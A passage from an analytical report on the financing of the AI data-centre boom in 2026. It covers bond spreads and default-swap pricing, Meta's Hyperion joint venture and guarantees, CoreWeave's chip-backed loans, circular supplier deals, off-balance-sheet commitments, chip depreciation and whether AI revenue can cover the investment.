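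AI companies needed more outside money just as borrowing became more expensive for everyone. The ECB reported in November 2026 that the main central banks were raising interest rates because energy prices had pushed up inflation, and that investors expected further increases. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November noted that government bond yields were near their highest in two decades in several rich countries. A company with the same spread over government bonds as a year earlier therefore pays more on a new bond. The report also said that AI investment may be raising interest rates around the world, because it increases the demand for capital.

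Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have grown too. In October 2025 Meta borrowed for 30 years at roughly 5.6 per cent, 0.98 percentage points more than the American government. In the same month, investors in its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana received 6.58 per cent on bonds that a separate company issued for the project, even though Meta was to be the tenant. On $27 billion of debt, the higher rate adds about $250 million a year in interest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that by November 2026 the ECB had found that hyperscalers' spreads had widened compared with those of other companies. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament that the companies' heavy bond sales had raised their borrowing costs in both dollars and euros.

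The clearest sign of worry came from credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller makes good the loss if a named borrower defaults. A fund that holds $10 million of a company's bonds might pay $100,000 a year, a premium of 1 per cent, to insure them for five years. Investors can also buy a swap without owning the bonds, as a bet that the company will get into trouble. Traders turn the premium into an estimate of the chance of default:

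p = 1 − e^(−5s / (1 − R))

Here p is the probability of a default within five years, s is the yearly premium, and R is the share of their money that lenders would get back. The usual assumption for R is 40 per cent. A premium of 1 per cent then implies an 8 per cent chance of default.

In mid-October 2026, DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying swaps that insure against default by CoreWeave and Oracle. The price of Oracle's swaps had already jumped by May, when analysts expected its capital expenditure to be about twice its operating cash flow. CoreWeave was in a much worse position, with an implied chance of default within five years above 60 per cent, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of one of its five-year bonds had fallen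 16 per cent since July, and the bond's yield had risen from 10 to 15 per cent.

A 60 per cent chance of default corresponds to a premium of about 11 per cent a year if lenders would recover 40 per cent of their money. But CoreWeave's lenders might recover less, since used chips could be hard to sell if several AI companies failed at once. Holders of defaulted telecom bonds in 2002 were left with about 17 cents on the dollar. At that recovery rate, the same premium implies a 48 per cent chance of default. The true chance is probably lower still, because sellers of swaps want a reward for taking the risk as well as compensation for expected losses. Some buyers may also be banks that have lent to CoreWeave and want to limit their losses, and their buying raises the premium even if they expect the company to survive.

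The higher yield affects CoreWeave only when it borrows again. Interest on a new $1 billion loan would be $150 million a year at October's 15 per cent, compared with $100 million at July's 10 per cent. A data centre that earns 12 per cent on its cost before interest would make money at the July rate and lose money at the October rate. Neoclouds grow by borrowing for each new batch of chips, so a high yield can stop their expansion long before they miss a payment.

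### Discipline or a turning credit cycle

These prices may mean that lenders are judging risk well, charging strong companies moderate spreads and weak ones much more. Greenwood and Hanson found that corporate bonds did badly after years in which risky companies had borrowed easily. CoreWeave's 15 per cent yield shows that lenders were no longer lending easily to the riskiest AI borrowers. According to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt for advanced computing, and those companies can afford it. Interest at 5 per cent on $800 billion would be $40 billion a year, less than a quarter of Amazon's operating cash flow alone.

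By November, the trouble had not spread far. Lagarde wrote that hyperscalers' bond sales had small and temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing, and no significant effect on European government bonds. 樊 notes that between the Fed's spring and autumn reports, spreads on investment-grade bonds hardly changed and those on high-yield bonds rose slightly.

The other reading is that the credit cycle has begun to turn and is affecting the weakest borrowers first. In the telecom boom, high-yield defaults started to rise in 1999, even though WorldCom could still sell nearly $12 billion of bonds in 2001. The ECB wrote that the "rapid shift towards debt finance" recalls both the dot-com and the subprime bubbles. Business development companies, which are funds that lend to mid-sized companies, had fallen in price by the autumn, and some were limiting investors' withdrawals.

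In February 2026 Fed staff were more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). Concern about AI then grew quickly among the market contacts whom the New York Fed surveyed. In the spring, 10 of 20 named AI among the main risks to the financial system, and in September and October 20 of 23 did, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The contacts were worried about expensive shares and uncertain returns as well as debt, so the increase only partly reflects concern about lending.

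The two readings predict different things for companies outside AI. If lenders are only being selective, a financially sound manufacturer should be able to refinance at about the same spread as before. If the cycle is turning, lenders become cautious about everyone, and the manufacturer pays a wider spread or cannot borrow. Evidence up to the end of November fits selective lending better. But higher government bond yields have already made refinancing more expensive for every company, and developers with short project loans will face those higher rates sooner than Meta or Alphabet.

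Lenders also became cautious only after making loans that they cannot take back. If neoclouds stop expanding because they cannot borrow, chipmakers and builders lose orders, and other AI companies' earnings fall too. Selective lending could then cause the wider downturn it was meant to guard against.

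## Leases, guarantees and circular deals in AI finance

A company can commit to paying for a data centre without borrowing. It can promise to rent the building for years, to buy a fixed amount of computing power whether or not it needs it, or to cover the rent if another tenant fails to pay. Lenders then lend to whoever builds the data centre, because they trust the company that made the promise. The borrower is usually a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it, so the loan does not appear among the debts of the company that will use the building. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) calls this "shadow borrowing", because the promises work much like debt.

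### Hyperion and Beignet

Meta began building Hyperion, a data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024. In October 2025 it sold 80 per cent of the project to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, and kept 20 per cent. The joint venture, called Beignet, raised $27.3 billion by selling bonds that pay 6.58 per cent and mature in 2049. The table uses figures from the lecture slides *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

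| Source of the money | Amount | Share of the project's value |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet's bonds | $27.3bn | 90% |
| Blue Owl funds' equity | $2.5bn | 8% |
| Meta's equity | $0.6bn | 2% |
| Total | $30.4bn | 100% |

Beignet's assets are therefore worth almost 10 times its equity, so a fall of just over 10 per cent in the value of the campus would wipe out the owners' money. Debt made up only 25 per cent of Meta's own financing at the end of 2025, with equity measured at book value.

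Meta (2025) announced that Blue Owl's funds had put about $7 billion of cash into the venture and that Meta had taken out about $3 billion. The $7 billion is larger than the funds' equity, presumably because it includes some of the borrowed money. The venture pays only for the buildings and long-lived equipment such as power lines and cooling, so Meta will have to buy the chips itself. The campus is designed to draw about 2 gigawatts, and at the cost per megawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh uses, its computing equipment would cost nearly $58 billion.

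### Why the lenders wanted a guarantee

Meta signed four-year leases, starting in 2029, with the right to leave at every renewal date. Five consecutive leases would last until the bonds mature. Meta did not want to commit to 20 years in one building because it will replace its chips every few years and cannot know how much computing it will need in 2040.

Lenders could not rely on those renewals. Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the deal, writes in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating agencies give little or no value to renewals a tenant can refuse. At an interest rate of 6.58 per cent, the first four years of rent could repay a loan of less than $10 billion.

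Meta closed the gap with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum after Meta leaves. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this promise set off a bidding war among lenders. Meta also took on the construction risks. *Study*, a newsletter analysis by findvalue23, reports that Meta must start paying rent in June 2029 even if the buildings are late, in return for credits against later rent, and must cover any costs above 105 per cent of the budget. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

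Meta used the same design in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds run by BlackRock took 80 per cent, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla borrowed $12.5 billion. Meta again signed a four-year lease with four options to extend, and guaranteed a value of about $13 billion, which declines over time.

### What Meta owes if it stays or leaves

If Meta stays, it owes rent. If Beignet repaid its bonds in equal yearly payments over the 20 years of the leases, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year. Given the safety margin that Van Nieuwerburgh calculates, Meta's rent would have to leave Beignet about $2.8 billion a year after costs, or roughly $56 billion over the 20 years.

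If Meta leaves, the venture puts the campus up for sale, and Meta owes:

payment = the larger of 0 and (G − S)

Here G is the guaranteed minimum and S is the sale price. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the contract sets the minimum high enough to pay off the bonds. The table assumes that G equals the debt still outstanding under equal yearly payments.

| Meta leaves in | Debt left | Meta pays if the campus sells for $20bn | Meta pays if it sells for $10bn |
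|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2bn | $4.2bn | $14.2bn |
| 2037 | $20.3bn | $0.3bn | $10.3bn |
| 2041 | $15.1bn | nothing | $5.1bn |
| 2045 | $8.5bn | nothing | nothing |

The guarantee covers the first 16 years, up to the last renewal date in 2045. After that, a final four-year lease would run until the bonds mature. Meta can also give up part of the campus and keep the rest.

Suppose Meta no longer needed Hyperion in 2033. Staying would mean 16 more years of rent, worth about $27 billion at that date, while leaving would cost $14.2 billion even if the campus sold for only $10 billion. The right to leave is therefore valuable to Meta, but if data centre values slumped, Meta would still lose money before the bondholders did. The bondholders' main risk is that Meta cannot pay. That is most likely if AI disappoints badly, which is also when the campus would be hardest to sell.

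### A margin of 11 per cent

The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026) reports a ratio of 1.12 for Beignet, from a version of the paper that Van Nieuwerburgh prepared for a Brookings conference in September 2026. At that ratio, Beignet can lose only about 11 per cent of its income (1 − 1/1.12) before its income no longer covers the payments. The building in the first section earned $8 million against interest of $4.8 million, so it could have lost 40 per cent.

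Such thin margins are common in these deals. The rating agency KBRA calculated an average ratio of 1.14 for $14 billion of notes financing a Michigan campus for Oracle, which allows a fall of about 12 per cent. Lenders accept this because the rent is fixed. In the lease that rating agencies prefer, the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so these costs do not come out of the rent. Clifford Chance warns about clauses that let tenants pay less when the power fails or the service is poor, because even a modest reduction could use up the margin.

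The margin would protect Beignet against disputes and small deductions of that kind, but it would help little if Meta stopped paying, because the loss would far exceed 11 per cent. A ratio of 1.12 would be alarming for ordinary property with many tenants, but for Hyperion it mostly shows how completely the lenders depend on one company.

### Why Meta books neither promise in advance

Under American accounting rules, a company counts a lease renewal as a liability only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which Van Nieuwerburgh takes to mean a chance of at least 70 per cent. It records a guarantee like Meta's only if a payment is probable. Suppose Meta thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of renewing in 2033, and that if it leaves there is an even chance that the campus will sell for less than the minimum. The renewal falls short of 70 per cent, and the chance of paying under the guarantee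 is 40 per cent times one half, or 20 per cent, which is not probable. Only the first four years of rent will appear on the balance sheet, and only once the lease starts in 2029.

Meta wrote in a filing that payments under the Louisiana guarantee "are not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta is certain to owe either rent or a guarantee payment, yet its balance sheet shows neither. This is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. But Meta is certain to bear either the rent or the risk of a low sale price, and neither is on its balance sheet.

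Beignet's own debt stays off Meta's balance sheet for a different reason. A company has to include a vehicle's debts in its accounts if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and stands to take a large share of its losses or gains. Meta concluded that it does not meet both conditions. The judgement is difficult because Meta manages the construction and the property and guarantees much of the property's value. EY, Meta's auditor, listed the question as a "key audit matter", according to *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Auditors use that label for the hardest judgements in a set of accounts, and it does not mean they found an error.

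Meta still discloses its exposure to the venture, which Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs* reports as a maximum of $45.95 billion at the end of 2025. This exceeds Beignet's entire debt because it adds up Meta's equity, lease commitments, expected future funding and the most it could pay under the guarantee.

### What the structure costs and gains Meta

Beignet's bonds paid about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's own bonds would have. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at $5.7 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through higher rent. Part of the extra interest was due to the bond's huge size and unfamiliarity. Soon after the sale, the bond's price rose from 100 to 110 and its yield fell from 6.58 to 5.68 per cent, which suggests that Beignet could have borrowed for about 0.9 points less. The bond manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of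 the bonds and made about $2 billion.

In return, Meta keeps its reported debt low and can still scale down every four years. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the biggest gain is in Meta's share price. Investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a software company than at a company that owns expensive infrastructure, so Meta has reason to keep buildings off its books. Meta was worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so a 0.35 per cent fall in its value would have cost shareholders as much as the extra interest.

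This argument assumes that investors look mainly at the balance sheet. Investors who read the notes to the accounts would count Hyperion anyway, so the structure would give Meta little except flexibility. Lenders and rating agencies have paid more attention since the deal. S&P left both promises out of its measure of Meta's debt in early 2026, but later changed its outlook on Meta, Beignet and Sopaipilla to negative. By late October PIMCO had sold about half of its Hyperion bonds, before prices fell.

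Oracle has borrowed more openly, raising roughly $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year, according to the trade publication Capacity. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing the strain of AI spending and the company's dependence on a few customers.

### Loans secured on chips

Hyperion's lenders have a claim on buildings and power equipment, which may last for decades. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, has borrowed against the chips themselves. It puts a batch of chips and the customer contracts that will pay for them into a subsidiary, which borrows most of the chips' cost. The customers' payments go first to the lenders, and CoreWeave can use what is left. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips and the contracts. In 2024 Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ were among the investors that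 lent CoreWeave $7.5 billion.

Lending against chips resembles lending against aircraft, as Van Nieuwerburgh notes, but an airliner can fly for decades and hundreds of airlines could use it. Chips lose value much faster, and few customers could replace one that leaves. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

The contract is therefore better security than the chips while it lasts. Schmedders points out that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Suppose a subsidiary buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million at 10 per cent over five years, so that it owes $211 million a year. Its customer contract brings in $300 million a year after running costs, but lasts only three years.

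| | Years 1 to 3, under contract | Years 4 and 5, if rental prices fall 20% | Years 4 and 5, if they fall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | $300m | $240m | $150m |
| Debt payments due | $211m | $211m | $211m |
| Coverage ratio | 1.42 | 1.14 | 0.71 |

When the contract ends, the subsidiary still owes $366 million. If rental prices have halved, two more years of income are worth about $260 million, so seizing the chips would not repay the lenders in full. The $267 million the subsidiary had left over in the first three years would more than cover the shortfall, but only if the lenders made it keep the money, because a fast-growing company would rather spend it on the next batch of chips.

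If the lenders insisted that the loan end with the contract, three annual payments of $300 million would repay a loan of only $746 million, and CoreWeave would have to put in more of its own money. The longer loan lets it build more with less equity, but once the contract ends, repayment depends on the rental price of three-year-old chips.

Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave its chips, has reduced this risk by promising to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Chicago Booth's Hepp puts the promise at $6.3 billion and treats it as support from a supplier to a customer. That amount is slightly more than the cost of equipping one 200-megawatt campus. The promise is most valuable to lenders if CoreWeave loses a customer while demand for computing stays strong. If demand fell everywhere, many neoclouds would have unsold capacity at once, and Nvidia would have to pay for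 computing it did not need while its chip sales were falling.

Chip leasing has spread beyond the neoclouds. Hepp also describes a $35 billion vehicle that uses a sale and lease of chips to supply computing for Anthropic.

### How suppliers finance their customers

Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer whose spending returns to the supplier as revenue. Lucent and Nortel did this by lending to telecom carriers. AI deals rely more on shares and guarantees.

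| Supplier | Customer | What the supplier provides | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI, at a campus in Ohio | a guarantee of up to $105bn | a likely home for its chips |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | up to $15bn for shares | $30bn of promised cloud purchases, running on Nvidia's chips |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | money for shares, and a guarantee of leases in Kentucky | purchases of computing |
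| Amazon | Anthropic | money for shares | purchases of computing |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | a promise to buy unsold capacity | orders for chips |

The Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed in August 2026, is the largest of these by far. The developer SB Energy is building the campus, and OpenAI is to rent it. SB Energy's backer, the Japanese group SoftBank, is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia would pay if the tenant became insolvent or persistently failed to pay. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, and it shrinks over 20 years.

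Some circular deals involve several companies. OpenAI has promised to buy large amounts of computing from Oracle, and Oracle has committed to buy Nvidia chips to provide it. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with chips it had bought to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia would lose future orders and have to pay on its guarantee in Ohio.

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a $7.5 billion gross profit on the sale without receiving any outside money, as Lucent did when it financed sales with loans. If the AI company's shares become worthless, the chipmaker loses only the $2.5 billion in cash it spent making the chips. But if investors value the chipmaker at 30 times profit, this one sale may have added $225 billion to its market value.

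Critics therefore argue that such deals disguise how much customers would buy with their own money. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) describes growth being used as collateral for more growth, and lists circular financing among the weaknesses of the boom. The deals also tie the companies' finances together. If a customer fails, a supplier that has guaranteed its rent and bought its shares loses money on both, as well as losing future orders.

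Defenders reply that the computing exists and that people use it. Telecom carriers could swap fibre that few customers were using, whereas AI companies have been short of computing. In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh set out the industry's case that empty space in data centres was at a record low, rents were at a record high, and developers were building only for tenants who had already signed. On this view, if one tenant disappeared, others would want its space.

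A guarantee can also give the guarantor rights to the leased capacity. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, argues that Google secured such rights by backing Anthropic's Kentucky leases. A company with its own cloud business could use the building or rent it to others. That would be harder for a chipmaker such as Nvidia, so the same guarantee is riskier for it.

The strength of both arguments depends on whether other buyers are waiting. While chips are scarce, a supplier that finances one customer is mostly choosing who gets them, since it could have sold them to someone else for cash. Once supply catches up, the financed sales would not have happened otherwise, and reported demand becomes misleading when investors most need an accurate measure of it. Low vacancy in early 2026 supports the defenders' case for that date, but it is weaker evidence about the future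 because some tenants were spending investors' money and much AI use was free to the user.

The size of the supplier's contribution also matters. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion, so at least half of that spending had to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Anthropic's share sale has since made it less dependent on its suppliers. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is harder to judge this way because it costs Nvidia nothing unless the tenant fails.

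### What the $3 trillion counts

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve estimated that the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom together had more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not count as debt. Lichtenberg reports that these included more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it doesn't take delivery. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) quotes Fed governor Michael Barr's warning that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt.

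The rating agency Moody's had published much smaller figures in February. It found that the hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February 2026 | hyperscalers' leases, all | $970bn |
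| Moody's | February 2026 | hyperscalers' leases not on the balance sheet | $660bn |
| Federal Reserve | mid-2026 | seven companies' leases yet to begin | over $1tn |
| Federal Reserve | mid-2026 | their purchase contracts and guarantees | over $2tn |
| Cape Fear Advisors | mid-2026 | leases yet to begin | $1.14tn |
| Cape Fear Advisors | mid-2026 | purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn |
| Cape Fear Advisors | mid-2026 | guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $0.12tn |

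Most of the gap comes from the purchase contracts, which Moody's left out. Moody's $660 billion and the Fed's $1 trillion are comparable because both cover leases that the companies have signed but not yet recorded. The Fed's group also includes Nvidia and Broadcom, but they mainly design chips and rent few data centres, so the difference between these two figures probably reflects new leases signed in the first half of 2026.

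Guarantees make up about 4 per cent of the rebuilt total, or 7 per cent with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came too late for the mid-2026 figures. Most of the rest is what the companies have agreed to rent and buy for themselves. Microsoft has $329 billion of leases yet to begin, and Alphabet has $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content.

The companies will receive buildings, electricity and chips in return for most of the $3 trillion, and lenders could not demand the sum immediately. The Fed also counts payments due decades from now at face value. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at an interest rate of 6 per cent the payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. Some activity also appears in the total more than once. If Meta agrees to buy computing from Google, and Google orders chips from Broadcom to provide it, both contracts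 are included.

In another respect the figure is too low, because it omits the obligations of companies outside the seven, such as OpenAI's rent in Ohio and the debts of developers and neoclouds. These companies are weaker, and if one failed, any guarantor of its obligations would have to pay.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, puts Meta's AI commitments at $454.52 billion in the third quarter. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's accounts for March, shows that the company then had $182.88 billion of leases yet to begin, some lasting up to 30 years, and $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel. Meta had also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity from a cloud company if it could not be sold to others, much as Nvidia had done for CoreWeave.

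Fisher judged a debt burden by the payments due within the year, which show the strain better than the total does. Of the $237.67 billion, Meta had to pay about $42 billion in the last nine months of 2026 and $48 billion in 2027. The 2027 payments equal about two-fifths of the cash its business brought in during 2025. Meta can afford these payments, but it cannot cut them if AI revenue disappoints, as it could the rest of its capital expenditure.

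## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

Hyperscalers could meet their fixed payments from their older businesses for some years even if AI earned little. Neoclouds, AI developers and the separate companies that own single data centres could not, so their lenders depend largely on what customers pay for AI. Whether those payments will be enough depends more on how long the chips last and how much they rent for than on interest rates.

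### What a data centre has to earn

The 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced at $8.2 billion needs $5.6 billion of computing equipment and $2.6 billion of buildings and power connections. Suppose its owners borrow the full amount and repay each part in equal yearly instalments over its working life:

payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here C is the cost, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 7 per cent, the buildings and power connections cost $0.25 billion a year over 20 years. The equipment costs $1.37 billion a year if it lasts five years and $2.13 billion if it lasts three. The campus therefore has to earn about $1.6 billion a year with five-year equipment, or $2.4 billion with three-year equipment, on top of the cost of electricity and staff.

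| Interest rate | Equipment lasts 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5bn | $1.8bn | $2.3bn |
| 7% | $1.6bn | $1.9bn | $2.4bn |
| 10% | $1.8bn | $2.1bn | $2.6bn |
| 15% | $2.1bn | $2.4bn | $2.9bn |

Cutting the equipment's life from five years to three raises the payment by almost half. Raising the interest rate from 7 to 15 per cent raises it by less than a third. One of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15 per cent in October 2026. In practice lenders advance only part of the cost, but the owners want a return on the rest, usually higher than the lenders' interest rate.

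These payments are easier to compare with market rents when expressed as a rent per chip. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that AI chips use about 70 per cent of the campus's power. If a rack of 72 chips draws 100 kilowatts, the campus holds about 1,400 racks, or 100,000 chips. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) put electricity, maintenance and other running costs at about $190,000 a year per rack. The table adds these costs to the payments and shows the hourly rent per chip at which the owners break even.

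| Share of chips rented out | 5 years, 7% | 5 years, 10% | 3 years, 7% | 3 years, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.13 | $2.32 | $3.00 | $3.20 |
| 80% | $2.66 | $2.90 | $3.74 | $4.00 |
| 60% | $3.54 | $3.87 | $4.99 | $5.33 |

In October 2025 CoreWeave's list price for chips of this kind was $10.50 an hour, about twice the highest rent in the table. From prices like this, Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a fully used data centre pays for itself in about a year, but they warned that they could not measure the discounts large customers get on long contracts. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, it told investors that its contracts repaid the cost of the equipment in about two and a half years on average. That would leave about two and a half years to earn more if the chips last five years, but only about six months if they last three.

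### How long the chips last

Depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment in a company's accounts, depends on how long the company expects to use the equipment. At the end of 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave expected their servers to last about six years, and Meta expected five and a half. Amazon had shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Depreciation on the campus's $5.6 billion of equipment is $0.93 billion a year over six years and $1.87 billion a year over three, so the choice between these estimates changes reported profit by nearly $1 billion a year.

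Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against subprime mortgages, argued in November 2025 that AI chips are useful for only two to three years. He estimated that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use for that long.

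Chip rents give some support to both sides. Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, cost about $8 an hour to rent in 2023 and $2 to $3 by 2025. Anyone who had borrowed on the assumption that the rent would stay at $8 was in trouble, even if every chip still worked. But CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that its A100 chips, a 2020 model, were all rented out, and that a batch of H100s had been rented out again at 95 per cent of the previous price. Google said its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. These are the companies' own statements, made while computing capacity was scarce, and a chip can be fully in use at a low rent.

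Carpinelli and colleagues expect owners to move ageing chips to easier work, which lengthens the chips' useful life. They think critics exaggerate the threat to profits but are right to worry about cash, because owners have to keep buying replacements. If equipment prices stay the same, equipping the campus for 20 years costs $22 billion if each set of equipment lasts five years, which requires four sets, and about $37 billion if each lasts three. The buildings and power connections cost only $2.6 billion.

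Limited electricity may lead owners to replace chips that still work. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power the main constraint on large training sites. If new chips do four times as much work with the same electricity, an owner with no spare power who keeps the old chips gives up three-quarters of what the site could produce, so scrapping them early may be more profitable. If new chips are hard to get, the owner will keep the old ones. Buildings can also become outdated, because a rack of AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a rack of older servers, and a later generation may need different cooling. If the buildings and power connections lasted 10 years instead of 20, the yearly payment would rise by about $0.12 billion.

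### What AI brings in

Anthropic's revenue is the clearest measure of what customers pay for AI, because the company sells little else and had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI has not gone public, and its figures come from press reports.

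| Business | Latest revenue | Growth | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026 | 47% in a quarter, about 12-fold in a year | loss of $0.6bn |
| OpenAI | $50bn a year, at the rate of late November 2026 | flat for two months | loss of $13.5bn in a quarter |
| Amazon's cloud | about $46bn in the third quarter of 2026 | 39% in a year | profitable |

OpenAI's sales grew by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, then stalled after customers responded coolly to its GPT-6.2 model. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts November's annualised revenue about 20 per cent below the company's target. OpenAI calculates this figure partly by projecting how much customers will use its products, so the figure is less reliable than Anthropic's published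 revenue.

Cloud revenue is much larger but harder to interpret. Carpinelli and colleagues count about $350 billion for Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the year to September 2025, and think ordinary services such as web hosting probably still made up most of it. Part of the rest comes from AI developers, so adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' counts some money twice. Some of what the developers pay also began as investments from the cloud companies.

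Anthropic and OpenAI together are earning about $118 billion a year, if Anthropic's third quarter is multiplied by four. The figures and forecasts in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) imply that from 2024 to 2026 the five hyperscalers will have spent roughly $910 billion on top of the $150 billion a year they spent before the boom. If all of that extra money went to AI in the same proportions as at Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, it would have to earn $180 billion a year after running costs if the chips last five years, or $265 billion if they last three.

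The two developers' revenue is therefore well short of what the hyperscalers need, and the developers also have to pay for researchers and other costs from it. The hyperscalers also rent chips directly to other companies, and Meta and Google use AI to sell more advertising. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 is also not yet earning revenue. But Wachter and Wachter estimate that spending will be $1.09 trillion in 2027, which on the same assumptions would raise the revenue needed by another $185 billion to $275 billion a year.

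Anthropic faces a similar test. By the end of September it had agreed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It has to pay $69.8 billion of this by September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments between those dates average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit before its share sale, so it could survive a year without growth. It could not keep paying $116 billion a year for long unless its revenue rose well above that amount.

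### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research firm Gartner (2026) warned in October that companies might have to write down (lower the recorded value of) more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) sets out the calculation. Gartner expects AI capital expenditure of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

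The revenue forecast is low partly because much of what customers spend never reaches the owners of the chips. *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects companies with significant infrastructure to earn less than half of all AI revenue, with the rest going to companies that sell models and software but rent their computing. Still, $3.6 trillion over six years averages $600 billion a year, about five times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. Gartner's estimate of the gap therefore already assumes very fast growth.

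The $8.5 trillion is harder to defend. It exceeds all capital expenditure up to 2030, so Gartner appears to expect even a data centre that opens in 2030 to repay its cost by the end of that year. Suppose instead that spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, totalling $7.5 trillion, and that each year's data centres start earning the year after. With the campus's costs, a 12 per cent return and chips that last five years, owners would need about $3.8 trillion by the end of 2030, including running costs. With chips that last three years, they would need about $4.6 trillion. The gap would then be between $0.2 trillion and $1 trillion, although owners would still have years of payments ahead on the newest sites.

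Gartner does not expect owners to earn a 12 per cent return until the end of 2032 at the earliest. The hyperscalers could probably finance that delay from their other businesses, but neoclouds have less time. Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before new chips replace the current ones. It predicts that more than 80 per cent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) cites a recent report by the consultancy Bain that found a similar mismatch between spending and revenue.

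### The case that revenue will catch up

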